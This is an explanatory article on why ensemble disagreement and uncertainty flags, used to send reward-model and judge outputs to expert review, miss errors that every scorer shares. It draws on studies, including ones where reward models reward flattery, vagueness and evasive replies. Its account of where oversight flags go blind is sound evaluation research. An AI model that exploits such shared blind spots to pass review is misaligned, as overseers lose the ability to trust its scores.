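# Shared errors that ensemble disagreement and uncertainty flags miss

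## How disagreement and uncertainty choose which outputs experts see

Developers of language models need to grade far more text than people can read, so software does most of the grading and human experts check a small part of it. The software often selects that part, sending an output to an expert when several automatic scorers disagree about it or when one scorer reports low confidence. This makes good use of experts' limited time as long as the flagged outputs are the ones most likely to be wrong. But if every scorer makes the same mistake with high confidence, the output isn't flagged for an expert to read.

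### Reward models and judges

A reward model is a model that engineers train on human preferences so that it gives an output a score. The training data are comparisons: a person sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. The usual recipe, which Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, set out, is the Bradley–Terry model. It ties the probability that people prefer answer $y_2$ to answer $y_1$, for a prompt $x$, to the gap between the two scores:

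$$P(y_2 \text{ beats } y_1 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_2)-r(x,y_1))}}$$

A gap of 0 means an even chance, a gap of 1 means a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 means a 95% chance. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people made as likely as possible. Developers may then generate several answers and keep the one with the highest score, or use reinforcement learning to train a language model to write answers that score well.

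A judge is a language model prompted to grade an output or to choose between two. It needs no preference training of its own, so it is quick to set up for a new task.

An ensemble is a set of reward models that score the same output and have their scores combined. A panel is a set of judges that vote on the same item. The members of an ensemble can be very similar. Eisenstein and colleagues built ensembles of five reward models that differed only in the random seed used in training. The ensemble in *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) has even less variety, because its members share one frozen language model and differ only in the small networks on top of it.

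### Why experts read so few outputs

Good expert grading is slow and expensive. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) tested models on tasks from 44 occupations and asked professionals in each occupation to compare the results without knowing who had produced them. A comparison took over an hour on average. Each model went through nine comparisons on each of 220 tasks, or 1,980 in all. At an hour each, that is about a year of full-time work per model, though graders could save time by ranking several results in one sitting. Even for short summaries, Gleave and Irving (2022) estimated in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* that 100,000 comparisons at five minutes each would take over four years of full-time work.

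The automatic grader that Patwardhan and colleagues trained agreed with the experts 66% of the time, close to the 71% rate at which the experts agreed with each other. The experts are therefore an imperfect standard too. Calling a score "wrong" requires a reference label, meaning a quality label from outside the ensemble or panel, such as an expert's verdict or an exact test.

### The common flags

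A flag is a rule that sends an output to an expert when disagreement or uncertainty is high. Teams often rank outputs by disagreement or uncertainty and send as many from the top as the experts can read.

The usual measure of ensemble disagreement is the variance or standard deviation of the members' predictions. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) calls ensemble disagreement the most common uncertainty-based rule for picking comparisons. This measure can mislead when applied to raw scores, because Bradley–Terry training fixes only the gaps between scores. Two reward models can agree on every comparison for a prompt even if one scores every response ten points higher than the other. To address this, Eisenstein and colleagues added a penalty that pulls the sum of the two scores in each training pair towards zero. Measuring the spread of predicted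 preferences instead also avoids the problem.

When a panel of judges marks outputs, a split vote, such as three to two, serves as the flag. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), two judges marked models' answers to riddles from many cultures. Where the judges split, human markers disagreed with each other on 27% of answers, 8.4 times the rate where the judges agreed. Split votes are therefore informative, but the two judges had about two-thirds of their errors in common, and a split vote cannot flag an error that both make.

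A single scorer can also raise a flag. If a reward model gives answer A a 52% chance of beating answer B, the signal is that the probability is close to one half. Some judges also output probabilities. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) takes the highest probability that a judge gives to any label as the judge's confidence, accepts confident verdicts and passes the others to a stronger judge. Passing an item to a stronger judge or a human expert is called escalation.

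Stated confidence is easier to get, because the judge can be prompted to give a number, perhaps from 0 to 100, with its verdict. But *JEV-as-a-Judge* notes that language models often attach high confidence to wrong answers.

The last common flag is variation across repeated calls. A judge's output involves random sampling, so the same prompt may produce a pass in seven runs out of ten and a fail in the other three. Disagreement between runs indicates that the verdict is unstable. But a judge can give the same wrong verdict in all ten runs, so consistency doesn't show that the verdict is correct.

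### Ignorance and real disagreement

Uncertainty has two sources, which call for different responses. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model hasn't learned, and more labels can reduce it. Suppose a reward model trained only on summaries of news stories has to score summaries of court rulings. Lawyers would mostly agree about which summary is right, so some labels from them would help the model learn to score these summaries.

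Aleatoric uncertainty comes from real variation in human answers, and more labels cannot reduce it. For example, if two summaries of a story are both accurate and half of all readers prefer the short one to the full one, the correct prediction is 50%, and a thousand more labels would not change that.

A probability near one half does not distinguish between these cases, but an ensemble can, at least in principle. Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, splits a judge's total uncertainty into an aleatoric part and an epistemic part that add up exactly, and the same arithmetic works for an ensemble. Total uncertainty is the entropy of the average prediction, where entropy is a measure that runs from 0 bits for a certain outcome to 1 bit for a fair coin. The aleatoric part is the average of the members' own entropies. The remainder is epistemic. Here are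 three invented comparisons, each with five reward models that predict the chance that answer A beats answer B:

| Comparison | Five predictions | Mean | Total (bits) | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar topic | 0.95, 0.90, 0.30, 0.20, 0.15 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| Matter of taste | 0.50 from all five | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Common mistake | 0.95 from all five | 0.95 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.00 |

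Flagging probabilities near one half sends experts the cases in the top two rows without distinguishing between them. If outputs are flagged for high ensemble variance instead, experts see only the unfamiliar topic, where a label is more useful.

Suppose that every expert prefers B in the bottom row. Neither flag selects that row for expert review. The models lack knowledge that labels would supply, so the uncertainty is epistemic by definition. Yet the measured epistemic part is zero, because the formula detects missing knowledge only where ensemble members differ. The formal split of error into common and individual parts makes this limit precise.

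Mixing up the two kinds of uncertainty wastes expert labels. Lail tested this on 3,113 sentence pairs from ChaosNLI, each labelled by 100 people, by asking a judge to predict how the 100 answers would divide. When experts could label a tenth of the pairs, ranking by epistemic uncertainty removed 15.0 units of prediction error, compared with 8.2 for ranking by total uncertainty. This is good evidence against using expert labels on items people disagree about, but rather weak evidence for Lail's estimator, because simply picking the pairs with the fewest labels so far removed 14.3 units.

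### Teaching the scorer and finding its errors

People flag outputs either to find wrong scores or to choose the labels that will improve the scorer most. These two purposes are easy to confuse. Flagging was first used for the second.

*Query by Committee* (Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky, 1992) describes a way to choose which inputs to label when labels are hard to obtain. The method trains several copies of a learner on the same data, then requests a label for an input on which half of the copies predict one answer and half the other. The paper's simplest example is a game of guessing a hidden number between 0 and 1, in which each question names a number and gets the reply "higher" or "lower". Suppose the replies so far place the hidden number between 0.4 and 0.6, so that every committee member's guess lies in that range. Asking about 0.9 would teach nothing, because all members already agree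 that the hidden number is lower, but asking about 0.5, where they split, cuts the range in half. The error falls exponentially with questions chosen this way, much faster than with random questions.

The analysis assumes that some version of the learner matches the hidden rule perfectly. If so, the true rule is always among the candidates that fit the labels, and when all of those candidates agree on an input, they must be right. This assumption doesn't hold for reward models or judges. They may all be wrong, so their agreement doesn't guarantee a correct answer.

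Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) applied the idea to human feedback in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. Three reward models predicted which of two short video clips a person would prefer. The program drew ten times as many pairs as people would see, then showed people the pairs on which the models' predictions varied most. The researchers called this method a crude approximation and reported that it hurt performance on some tasks.

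A flag can be good for finding errors but poor for choosing which labels to train on, or the reverse. When two answers are nearly tied, a scorer that must pick one will often contradict the reference label, so reviewing near-ties is a good way to find errors. But these labels are of little use for training, because the next expert might well have chosen the other answer. Gleave and Irving suspected this was why picking the least certain comparisons trained their reward model no better than picking at random. On an unfamiliar topic, the average score of an ensemble may be right most of the time, so a review finds few errors. Each label can still be useful for training because it settles a question on which the ensemble's members differ.

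Even for choosing training examples, the evidence is mixed. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) used an ensemble to guide which answers to compare. With fewer than 20,000 choices, its method matched a standard one that needed 200,000. The choices came from a large reward model instead of human raters, and the new method also updated its models continuously as choices came in, so the ensemble explains only part of the improvement. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found little or no gain over random choice, and each update took about twenty times as long. It tested only one selection rule, based on a single model's uncertainty rather than an ensemble, on models with at most 7 billion parameters. The two results don't really contradict each other. They also provide very little evidence about review, because both papers measured how good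 the trained model became, not how many wrong scores the selected comparisons contained.

Gleave and Irving directly measured the rank correlation between their ensemble's variance and the size of its error. It reached 0.36 at best, where 1 is a perfect match, so variance predicted error better than chance but was far from a reliable guide.

### Counting what a flag catches

Two numbers describe a flag used for review. Its yield is the fraction of flagged outputs that turn out to be wrongly scored. Its recall is the fraction of all wrongly scored outputs that the flag sends to experts. Take an invented batch of 1,000 outputs, of which 100 have wrong scores. The flag raises 200:

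| | Wrongly scored | Correctly scored | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 60 | 140 | 200 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 760 | 800 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Experts find 60 errors in the 200 flagged outputs, a yield of 30%. If they read 200 outputs at random, they would find about 20 errors, a yield of 10%, so the flag triples the number of errors they find in the same amount of reading. The flag catches 60 of the 100 errors, a recall of 60%. The other 40 are among the 800 outputs that nobody reads.

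A team can calculate the yield because experts have read every flagged output, but it can't calculate the recall without knowing how many errors the unread outputs contain. If the 800 unread outputs held 240 errors instead of 40, the yield would still be 30%, but the recall would be 20%. Someone has to read unflagged outputs, preferably a random sample, to tell these situations apart.

The effect of the 40 errors depends on whether they share a cause. Suppose each one shifts a score by one point. Unrelated errors that raise some scores and lower others largely cancel, and typically move the average over 1,000 outputs by about 0.006 points. If a single fault causes all 40 and always adds a point, the average moves by 0.04 points, more than six times as far. The fault distorts a comparison between two systems even more when only one of them has it, because it raises only that system's scores.

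Selection then makes a repeated fault more common. Suppose 4% of a model's answers contain the fault, as in the example, and it always lifts an answer to the top of the ranking. If a developer generates 16 answers to each prompt and keeps the top-ranked one, about 48% of the kept answers will have the fault, because that is how often at least one of the 16 contains it. A model can't learn such a pattern from scattered errors.

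Unflagged outputs probably contain repeated faults. Eisenstein and colleagues show a long, evasive reply that every reward model in an ensemble rated favourably although its true quality was low. Language-model judges can also share errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 12 confident errors by a scorer named Jev on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations. Three language-model judges marked the same items and repeated Jev's wrong answer in 32 of 36 verdicts, compared with about 10 expected if their errors were independent. The sample is small and covers only confident errors, but those are the errors that a confidence flag misses, and a vote among the judges would also have missed most of them.

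## Why disagreement cannot reveal an error that every model shares

A panel of judges can outvote a mistake made by one member, but not a mistake they all share. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) uses short algebra to show why this holds for reward models and judges, and why a more sophisticated measure of disagreement would not help. The paper is a recent preprint, but this argument needs no experiments and takes only a few lines to check.

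### Splitting a score into quality and error

Suppose that $J$ scorers grade several responses to one prompt on a common scale. The score that member $j$ gives a response is the sum of three things:

$$S_j = q + b_j + e_j$$

Here $q$ is the true quality of the response. The offset $b_j$ is the constant amount that member $j$ adds to or subtracts from its score for every response to the prompt, so it doesn't affect which response that member ranks first. The error $e_j$ varies across responses and averages zero, because the offset includes any constant part.

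Each member's error has two parts, $e_j = c + u_j$, where the shared error $c$ is the same for every member and the member-specific error $u_j$ varies. If every member adds half a point to a response because it is long, that half point is part of $c$. If one member misreads a date and takes off half a point, that deduction is part of its $u_j$. Averaging the scores partly cancels the member-specific errors but leaves $c$ unchanged.

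To see how much error survives, suppose that each member's error has the same variance $\sigma^2$, which is its average squared size, and that the errors of two members have an average correlation of $\rho$. A correlation of 0 means that the errors are unrelated, and a correlation of 1 means that they are identical. Squaring the sum of all $J$ errors gives $J$ squares, which average $\sigma^2$ each, and $J(J-1)$ products of two different members' errors, which average $\rho\sigma^2$ each. Dividing by $J^2$ gives the variance of the mean error $\bar e$:

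$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e) = \frac{J\sigma^2 + J(J-1)\rho\sigma^2}{J^2} = \sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\rho\right)$$

Disagreement $D$ is the average squared distance between the members' scores and their mean. Every score contains the same $q$ and the same $c$, so both drop out when we subtract the mean. If the members also have equal offsets, only the distances between each $e_j$ and $\bar e$ remain. For any set of numbers, the average squared distance from the mean equals the average of the squares minus the square of the mean. The squares average $\sigma^2$, and the square of the mean averages $\mathrm{Var}(\bar e)$, so

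$$E[D] = \sigma^2 - \mathrm{Var}(\bar e) = \sigma^2\,\frac{J-1}{J}\,(1-\rho)$$

The error variance of the average and the expected disagreement therefore always add up to $\sigma^2$. As long as the individual members stay equally accurate, a rise in correlation adds to the ensemble's error exactly what it takes away from disagreement. Here are the values for five members with $\sigma^2 = 1$:

| Correlation of errors | Error variance of the average | Expected disagreement | Effective number of votes |
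|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 5 |
| 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.67 |
| 0.75 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 0 | 1 |

When the correlation between the models' errors rises from 0 to 0.75, the error variance of their average quadruples and their disagreement falls by three quarters. Someone who takes low disagreement as a sign of accuracy would therefore trust the ensemble more, even though it had become less reliable.

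The last column gives the effective number of votes, meaning the number of independent scorers whose average would be as accurate as this ensemble's:

$$J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1+(J-1)\rho}$$

Survey statisticians use the same formula to account for neighbours giving similar answers. It also shows how little a larger ensemble helps. At a correlation of 0.75, a hundred members are worth 1.33 independent votes, which is already close to the upper limit of $1/\rho$.

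Unequal offsets, which are why raw scores can mislead, also add to disagreement. If one of five scorers rates every response to a prompt a point higher than the others do, this adds 0.16 to the disagreement on each response. Afrin and Shihab point out that putting the scorers on a common scale overall doesn't remove offsets that arise on particular prompts. A flag that ranks outputs from many prompts can therefore pick some of them only because one scorer rated every response to their prompt higher than the other scorers did.

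### Two explanations for the same scores

Variance is only one way to summarise a set of scores, so perhaps some other statistic could bring the shared error to light. Afrin and Shihab prove that none can do so from the scores alone. Take any amount $h$, which may differ from response to response. Add it to the quality of the response and subtract it from every member's error:

$$S_j = (q+h) + b_j + (e_j - h)$$

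The two changes cancel, so every score stays the same, and the scores fit a quality of $q+h$ exactly as well as a quality of $q$. $h$ only has to average zero over the responses to the prompt, because any constant amount would belong to the offset.

Suppose three reward models give response A the scores 0.9, 0.8 and 1.0, and give response B the scores 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1. Here are two explanations:

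| Response | Scores | Quality if errors are small | Errors | Quality if there is a large shared error | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9, 0.8, 1.0 | 0.9 | 0, −0.1, +0.1 | 0.2 | +0.7, +0.6, +0.8 |
| B | 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.2 | 0, +0.1, −0.1 | 0.9 | −0.7, −0.6, −0.8 |

The ensemble has ranked the responses correctly if the errors are small, but if the shared error is large, every member scores the worse response higher by at least half a point. The six scores are identical in both cases, so anything calculated from them is too, including the variance, the correlations between members and the split into epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. Scoring more responses or adding more reward models would not distinguish the two cases, because the same substitution works for any number of each.

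An expert's grade for response A would show whether the models share an error in scoring it, provided that the expert doesn't make the same mistake and the grade isn't too noisy. The alternative is to assume something about how the scores arise, as the analysis behind *Query by Committee* did by assuming a perfect learner. Afrin and Shihab also mention CARE, a method that estimates quality and shared influences from judges' scores without reference labels. It works if its assumptions about the structure of the scores are right, but we can't tell from the scores alone whether what it estimates as quality is in fact quality.

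### When disagreement still points to errors

Disagreement does measure errors specific to individual members, which reviewers may have good reason to look for. Afrin and Shihab suggest that it can identify ambiguous prompts, poorly calibrated score ranges, and examples where a new label is likely to change the ensemble's predictions. It can also identify outputs on which the ensemble's average is wrong, if some outputs are harder than others for every member.

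Suppose the errors of five ensemble members have a correlation of 0.5, and each member's error variance is 1 on easy outputs and 4 on difficult ones. From easy to difficult outputs, the error variance of the average rises from 0.6 to 2.4 and expected disagreement rises from 0.4 to 1.6. Experts who read the outputs with the most disagreement will therefore mostly read the difficult ones, where the average tends to have larger errors.

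Now suppose that each member's error variance is 1 everywhere, but that the members' errors are uncorrelated on half of the outputs and have a correlation of 0.75 on the other half. Disagreement is higher on the uncorrelated half, where averaging has already removed most of the error. Experts who review that half will find an average squared error of 0.2 and skip the half where it is 0.8. They would find more error by choosing outputs at random, which would give an average of 0.5.

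Real batches presumably contain both kinds of variation, which would fit the weak link Gleave and Irving found between their ensemble's variance and its error. The algebra doesn't determine which kind dominates in a particular batch, because that depends on why the scorers make the same mistakes.

### Errors that scorers learn from the same sources

A reward model usually starts out as an existing language model, and it can inherit biases that this base model acquired in its original training, or pretraining. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten leading reward models built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. One prompt asked for the greatest thing ever in one word. They report that a reward model built on Gemma scored versions of "Love" highest, while one built on Llama scored versions of "Freedom" highest, although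 the same developer had trained both on the same preferences.

To isolate the effect, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from both base models with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two narrowed at first but stopped closing about a third of the way through training. It shrank substantially only with roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. Reward models built on a third base model, Alibaba's Qwen, still differed from the others after that many comparisons.

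If every member of an ensemble has the same base model, they all start with the same bias, and changing the random seed won't expose it. Mixing base models would make some of that bias visible as disagreement. But the evidence that this matters for expert review is indirect. The experiments mainly used one-word answers to questions about values, and scoring "Freedom" above "Love" isn't a mistake in the way that giving a false medical claim a high score is.

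Using different base models doesn't help much if the reward models then learn from the same faulty preferences. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested four reward models, two built on Gemma and two on Llama, all trained on the Skywork dataset. A language model rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature at a time: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. For each feature, the researchers compared the reward models' choices on 100 pairs of answers with the majority choice of three people. Averaged over the four models, the choices contradicted the people's on 39.4% of all pairs, and on more than half of the pairs that tested jargon or vagueness. These averages don't show how often all four models were wrong about the same pair.

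The errors may partly come from the habits of the people whose choices were used for training. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 comparisons from the training data and found that when only one of two answers used a list or similar structure, people picked it 65.5% of the time. For jargon the figure was only 54.4%, which alone seems a weak explanation for such frequent errors. Shared training data can't fully explain the errors either, because three AI judges from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic chose the flattering answer about 75–85% of the time, whereas people chose it about half the time.

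Expert review can also miss errors that come from rater habits, because experts may share those habits. The reward models very strongly preferred structured answers, yet they disagreed with the human raters on only about 15% of those pairs, because the raters also liked structure. If both the reward models and the expert reviewers overrate an answer because it contains a list, the review will confirm the mistaken score.

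### Outputs that are hard for everyone

Scorers can also fail together even if they learned nothing from a common source. Software engineers encountered this problem decades ago with N-version programming, in which separate teams write versions of the same program, every version runs on each input, and the system uses the majority answer. If the versions failed independently, a few would make a very reliable system.

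Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why independent work doesn't guarantee independent failures. Imagine a large population of programmers who could each write the program. For each input $x$, let $\theta(x)$ be the fraction of their programs that would fail on it. This is the difficulty of the input. If we pick two programmers at random, the chance that both of their programs fail on $x$ is $\theta(x)^2$. Averaging over all inputs gives

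$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta^2] = (E[\theta])^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta)$$

If two models failed independently, the rate at which both fail would be the square of the mean failure rate. The variance of difficulty across inputs adds to that rate, and it is zero only if all inputs are equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins that each land tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another, with both conditions equally likely. Each coin lands tails half of the time overall, but both land tails 26% of the time rather than 25%.

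Larger differences in difficulty have a much larger effect. Suppose that scorers mark outputs as right or wrong, and each is wrong on 10% of them. If all outputs are equally hard, two scorers will both be wrong on 1%. If instead every scorer guesses at random on a fifth of the outputs and gets the rest right, each is still wrong on 10%, but two scorers will both be wrong on 5%.

In this model, two scorers disagree on an output with probability $2\theta(1-\theta)$, where the difficulty $\theta$ is the share of all scorers who would get it wrong. The probability is 50% when half of them would get it wrong, but only 9.5% when either 95% or 5% would. The disagreement rate therefore can't distinguish an output that nearly every scorer gets wrong from one that nearly every scorer gets right. When most scorers would get an output wrong, adding votes doesn't help and can make the result worse. If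 each scorer has a 60% chance of being wrong, a majority of three has a 65% chance, and the figure approaches 100% as the panel grows.

Eckhardt and Lee had no data on how difficulty really varies, so they used distributions they thought plausible. In one, almost 99% of inputs would never cause any program to fail, and the average failure rate was 0.0002. If versions failed independently, five would be enough to bring the failure rate of the majority vote below one in a billion, but with the variation in difficulty it took seventeen.

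### Testing independently written programs

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, for a simplified anti-missile system that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. They were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to be accepted. The researchers then ran all 27 on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a carefully checked reference program.

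Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If failures were independent, their individual failure rates would imply about 127 such inputs. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. All the common faults that Knight and Leveson had found by then involved programs from both universities, so a shared background at one university doesn't explain the joint failures.

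Some of the common faults were mathematical errors. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives the same answer in exact arithmetic but not with the limited precision the task required. More than one programmer, when checking whether three points lie on a straight line, forgot that the angle between them can be 180 degrees as well as zero. The programmers also named very similar parts of the problem as the hardest. About half of the faults Knight and Leveson found involved two or more programs. They suggest another possible reason for this, which is that compilers and tests may more easily catch faults that occur in only one program, leaving the common ones behind.

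Some engineers had argued for testing safety-critical software by running two versions on many inputs and assuming that the output was correct whenever the versions agreed. That procedure would pass every input on which both versions failed in the same way. Knight and Leveson acknowledge that their own experiment would likewise have missed a fault that all 27 programs shared with the reference program. They also caution that they tested only one small problem, and that voting may still be worthwhile even if it improves reliability less than it would if the versions failed independently.

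A repeat of the experiment with AI coding agents supports both points. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) had five agent systems write programs from the original specification in three programming languages, using 23 different language models. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the acceptance tests. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if they failed independently. The most common fault was again geometric. To find the smallest circle that contains three points, many programs computed the circle that passes through all three, which is sometimes larger. Of the 146 pairs of failing programs written in different languages, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs.

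Voting among three programs still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. It helped most with the worst program, which failed on 10,469 inputs by itself, while no group of three failed on more than 419. But groups at the 95th and 99th percentiles also failed on 419 inputs, and in each of the three languages two or more programs failed together on exactly 419. This suggests that a large block of programs failed on the same 419 inputs. Voting corrected failures unique to one program, but whenever two of the three programs came from that block, the wrong answer won the vote on those inputs.

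## Choosing comparisons to label by ensemble variance

In Knight and Leveson's experiment, programs failed together even though students had written them separately. The members of a reward-model ensemble usually have far more in common than those programs did, because they start as copies of one pretrained language model. Gleave and Irving tested whether disagreement among such copies could still identify the comparisons most worth labelling, and found that it did no better than random choice. Later work has had more success, mostly with selection rules that use more than disagreement.

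### An ensemble built from one language model

Gleave and Irving used an existing dataset of human choices between machine-written summaries of Reddit posts, with 92,858 comparisons for training. To make each reward model, they copied a small version of DeepMind's Gopher language model, with 417 million parameters, and replaced its final layer with one that outputs a score. They then trained the whole network on the human choices.

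The members differed only in the random starting values of their new final layers and the random half of the data each was trained on. For each member, every comparison had an equal chance of counting double or not at all. This is a form of bootstrapping, which gives each member a different random resample of the same data. Everything the members had learned about language before this training came from the same model.

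### Picking one comparison out of sixteen

People had already labelled the whole collection, so the researchers could simulate a labelling project by hiding the labels. At each step the program drew 16 comparisons at random, selected one and revealed its label for training, until it had 4,096 labels. They compared four selection rules:

- Random selection took any of the 16.
- The least-confident rule took the comparison with a predicted probability closest to one half.
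- Thompson sampling picked an ensemble member at random and took the candidate to which that member gave the highest reward.
- The maximum-variance rule took the comparison on which the members' predicted probabilities varied most.

Gleave and Irving measured how often the reward model picked the same summary as the human labeller on comparisons it wasn't trained on. They ran each rule with five random seeds. None of the other three rules significantly beat random selection on Reddit posts or on a separate set of news summaries, and the same was true when they stopped at 1,024 labels.

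The experiment could easily have missed a small benefit. Even with all the training data, the 417-million-parameter reward model agreed with the labellers on only about 62% of the Reddit test comparisons, when guessing would give 50%. That figure, also from five seeds, had a margin of error of plus or minus three percentage points, so a rule that improved accuracy by one point would have been hard to distinguish from choosing comparisons at random. Gleave and Irving also note that their program could only choose from existing pairs of summaries, and that new pairs might have been more informative.

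### Comparing variance with a known error

Choosing comparisons by variance can fail even if variance is a good measure of uncertainty, so Gleave and Irving also checked the variance itself. To do this, they needed to know how wrong each prediction was. A single human choice can't show that, because one person answers only A or B even if 70% of people would prefer summary A.

They therefore trained a reward model on all the human choices and used it to simulate labels. If the model gave A a 70% chance of being chosen, the simulated label was A with a probability of 70%. They then trained an ensemble on a subset of the comparisons with these simulated labels. Because the researchers knew the exact probability behind every label, they could calculate the ensemble's error on each comparison. They measured this error with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities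 match and grows as they move apart.

The rank correlation between variance and error was 0.25 with 3 members and 0.36 with 42, the highest value found. Squaring 0.36 gives 0.13, so variance accounted for at most about 13% of the variation in error. If variance and error followed correlated bell curves, an expert who read the 10% of comparisons with the highest variance would see about 25% of the comparisons whose errors were in the worst tenth and miss the other 75%. Reading a random 10% would find about 10% of them.

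This correlation is the study's only direct evidence about finding errors, because the selection experiment measured only how much the reward model learned per label. The variance rule might therefore be somewhat useful for review even though it didn't help training.

On the other hand, 0.36 may be too high. Error here is measured as distance from a simulated labeller, so any mistake that the labeller shares with the ensemble is not counted. Gleave and Irving describe an earlier project in which a summarising model trained on 60,000 human comparisons learned to copy the opening sentences of articles. The researchers on that project attributed this to hurried labellers using copying as a quick sign of accuracy. If the simulated labeller and every ensemble member had picked up such a habit, the members would agree and the measured error would be close to zero.

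### Good calibration with large errors

The ensemble's averaged predictions were well calibrated. When it gave one summary about a 70% chance of winning, people chose that summary about 70% of the time. This is compatible with the weak correlation between variance and error, because calibration is about averages over groups of comparisons, while the correlation is about individual ones.

Suppose summary A is the longer of the two in each of 1,000 comparisons. In half of them, the extra length covers the main point of the post, and 90% of people choose A. In the other half, it is padding, and people split evenly. An ensemble that learned to use only length might give A a 70% chance every time. People would choose A in 450 of the first 500 comparisons and 250 of the rest, which is 70% overall, so the ensemble would be perfectly calibrated. But each prediction would be off by 20 percentage points.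 If every member uses only length in this way, the variance is zero throughout, and neither a calibration test nor a variance flag would reveal the problem.

### Whether the members were too similar

Gleave and Irving suspect that their ensemble members were too similar because they all came from one language model. In their view, staying close to a pretrained model lets a reward model learn from few labels but removes the variety that would make disagreement informative. They suggest training several smaller language models separately, which they didn't try. Eisenstein and colleagues later built ensembles from separate pretraining runs, but for a different purpose.

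The effect of ensemble size gives this explanation some indirect support. If the predictions follow a bell curve, a variance calculated from 3 members has a standard error as large as the variance itself. With 42 members, the standard error falls to about 22% of the variance. Much of the rise in correlation from 0.25 to 0.36 may therefore come from measuring the same disagreement more precisely. Gleave and Irving extrapolate that thousands of members might give good enough estimates. That seems optimistic, because 42 members already give a fairly good measure of the spread, and adding more of the same kind wouldn't expose an error that they all share.

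Gleave and Irving also considered two other explanations. The selection rule might use the uncertainty estimates poorly, or the comparisons might all be about equally informative, in which case no rule could beat random choice by much. They doubted that the rule alone was the cause, because choosing by variance had worked for Christiano and colleagues, who trained agents on eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games. Gleave and Irving read those results as showing that it made learning more efficient on about three quarters of the tasks.

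The reward models in that earlier work weren't built from one large pretrained model, which fits the idea that similarity was the problem. But the labels were different too. Christiano and colleagues compared their rule with random queries using simulated labels that exactly followed each task's true reward, so the disagreement between their reward models had little to do with noisy answers. Human choices between summaries are much noisier, and we can't tell from the success in robotics and games which difference mattered.

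### Avoiding repeated questions

Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024) ran a better test of the other two explanations in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*. They used the same Reddit comparisons and an ensemble of small networks on top of a frozen language model with 7 billion parameters. They started with a rule that picks the comparisons with the highest epistemic uncertainty, calculated with the same entropy formula that Lail uses. They treat this rule as equivalent to Gleave and Irving's variance rule, and it again did no better than random choice on Reddit posts. The result was the same with language models of 70 billion and 140 billion parameters, so the original model's small size was probably not the cause.

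Melo and colleagues found that the rule kept selecting pairs from the same posts. Only about 70% of the posts in each batch were distinct. The collection has only about 14,000 distinct posts, each with several pairs of summaries, and when the ensemble's members disagree about one pair, they will often disagree about the others from that post. Labelling several pairs from one post presumably gives the ensemble less new information than labelling pairs from different posts.

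Their solution was to select the comparison with the highest value of

$$U(x, y_1, y_2) + \beta\, H(X \cup \{x\})$$

Here $U$ is the epistemic uncertainty about which summary of post $x$ people prefer, $X$ is the set of posts selected so far, and $H$ measures how varied that set would be with $x$ added. The constant $\beta$ sets the weight of variety. The program calculates $H$ from distances between the language model's internal representations of the posts. It updates $H$ after every selection, so picking a comparison lowers the rank of others about the same or similar posts.

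The new rule matched random selection with 33% fewer labels on Reddit posts and 68% fewer on news articles. The reduction on Reddit was about the same with the two larger language models. Both terms in the rule contributed, and on news articles the disagreement rule alone beat random selection.

Choosing comparisons well saved a third of the labels, so the comparisons can't all have been equally informative. The selection rule also matters a lot, even when all the ensemble members share a language model. Poor uncertainty estimates are still a more likely cause of Gleave and Irving's negative result than repeated questions. Their program chose from only 16 random candidates at a time, which would have spread its choices over many posts.

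### Choosing which responses to compare

*Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) reported a much larger benefit from an ensemble whose members had even more in common. The reward model was an epistemic neural network, which takes an extra random input that selects one of many plausible versions of the model. Here it was an ensemble of ten small networks on top of a frozen copy of Google's Gemini Nano. A training penalty kept each network close to its own random starting values so that they wouldn't all converge on the same answer.

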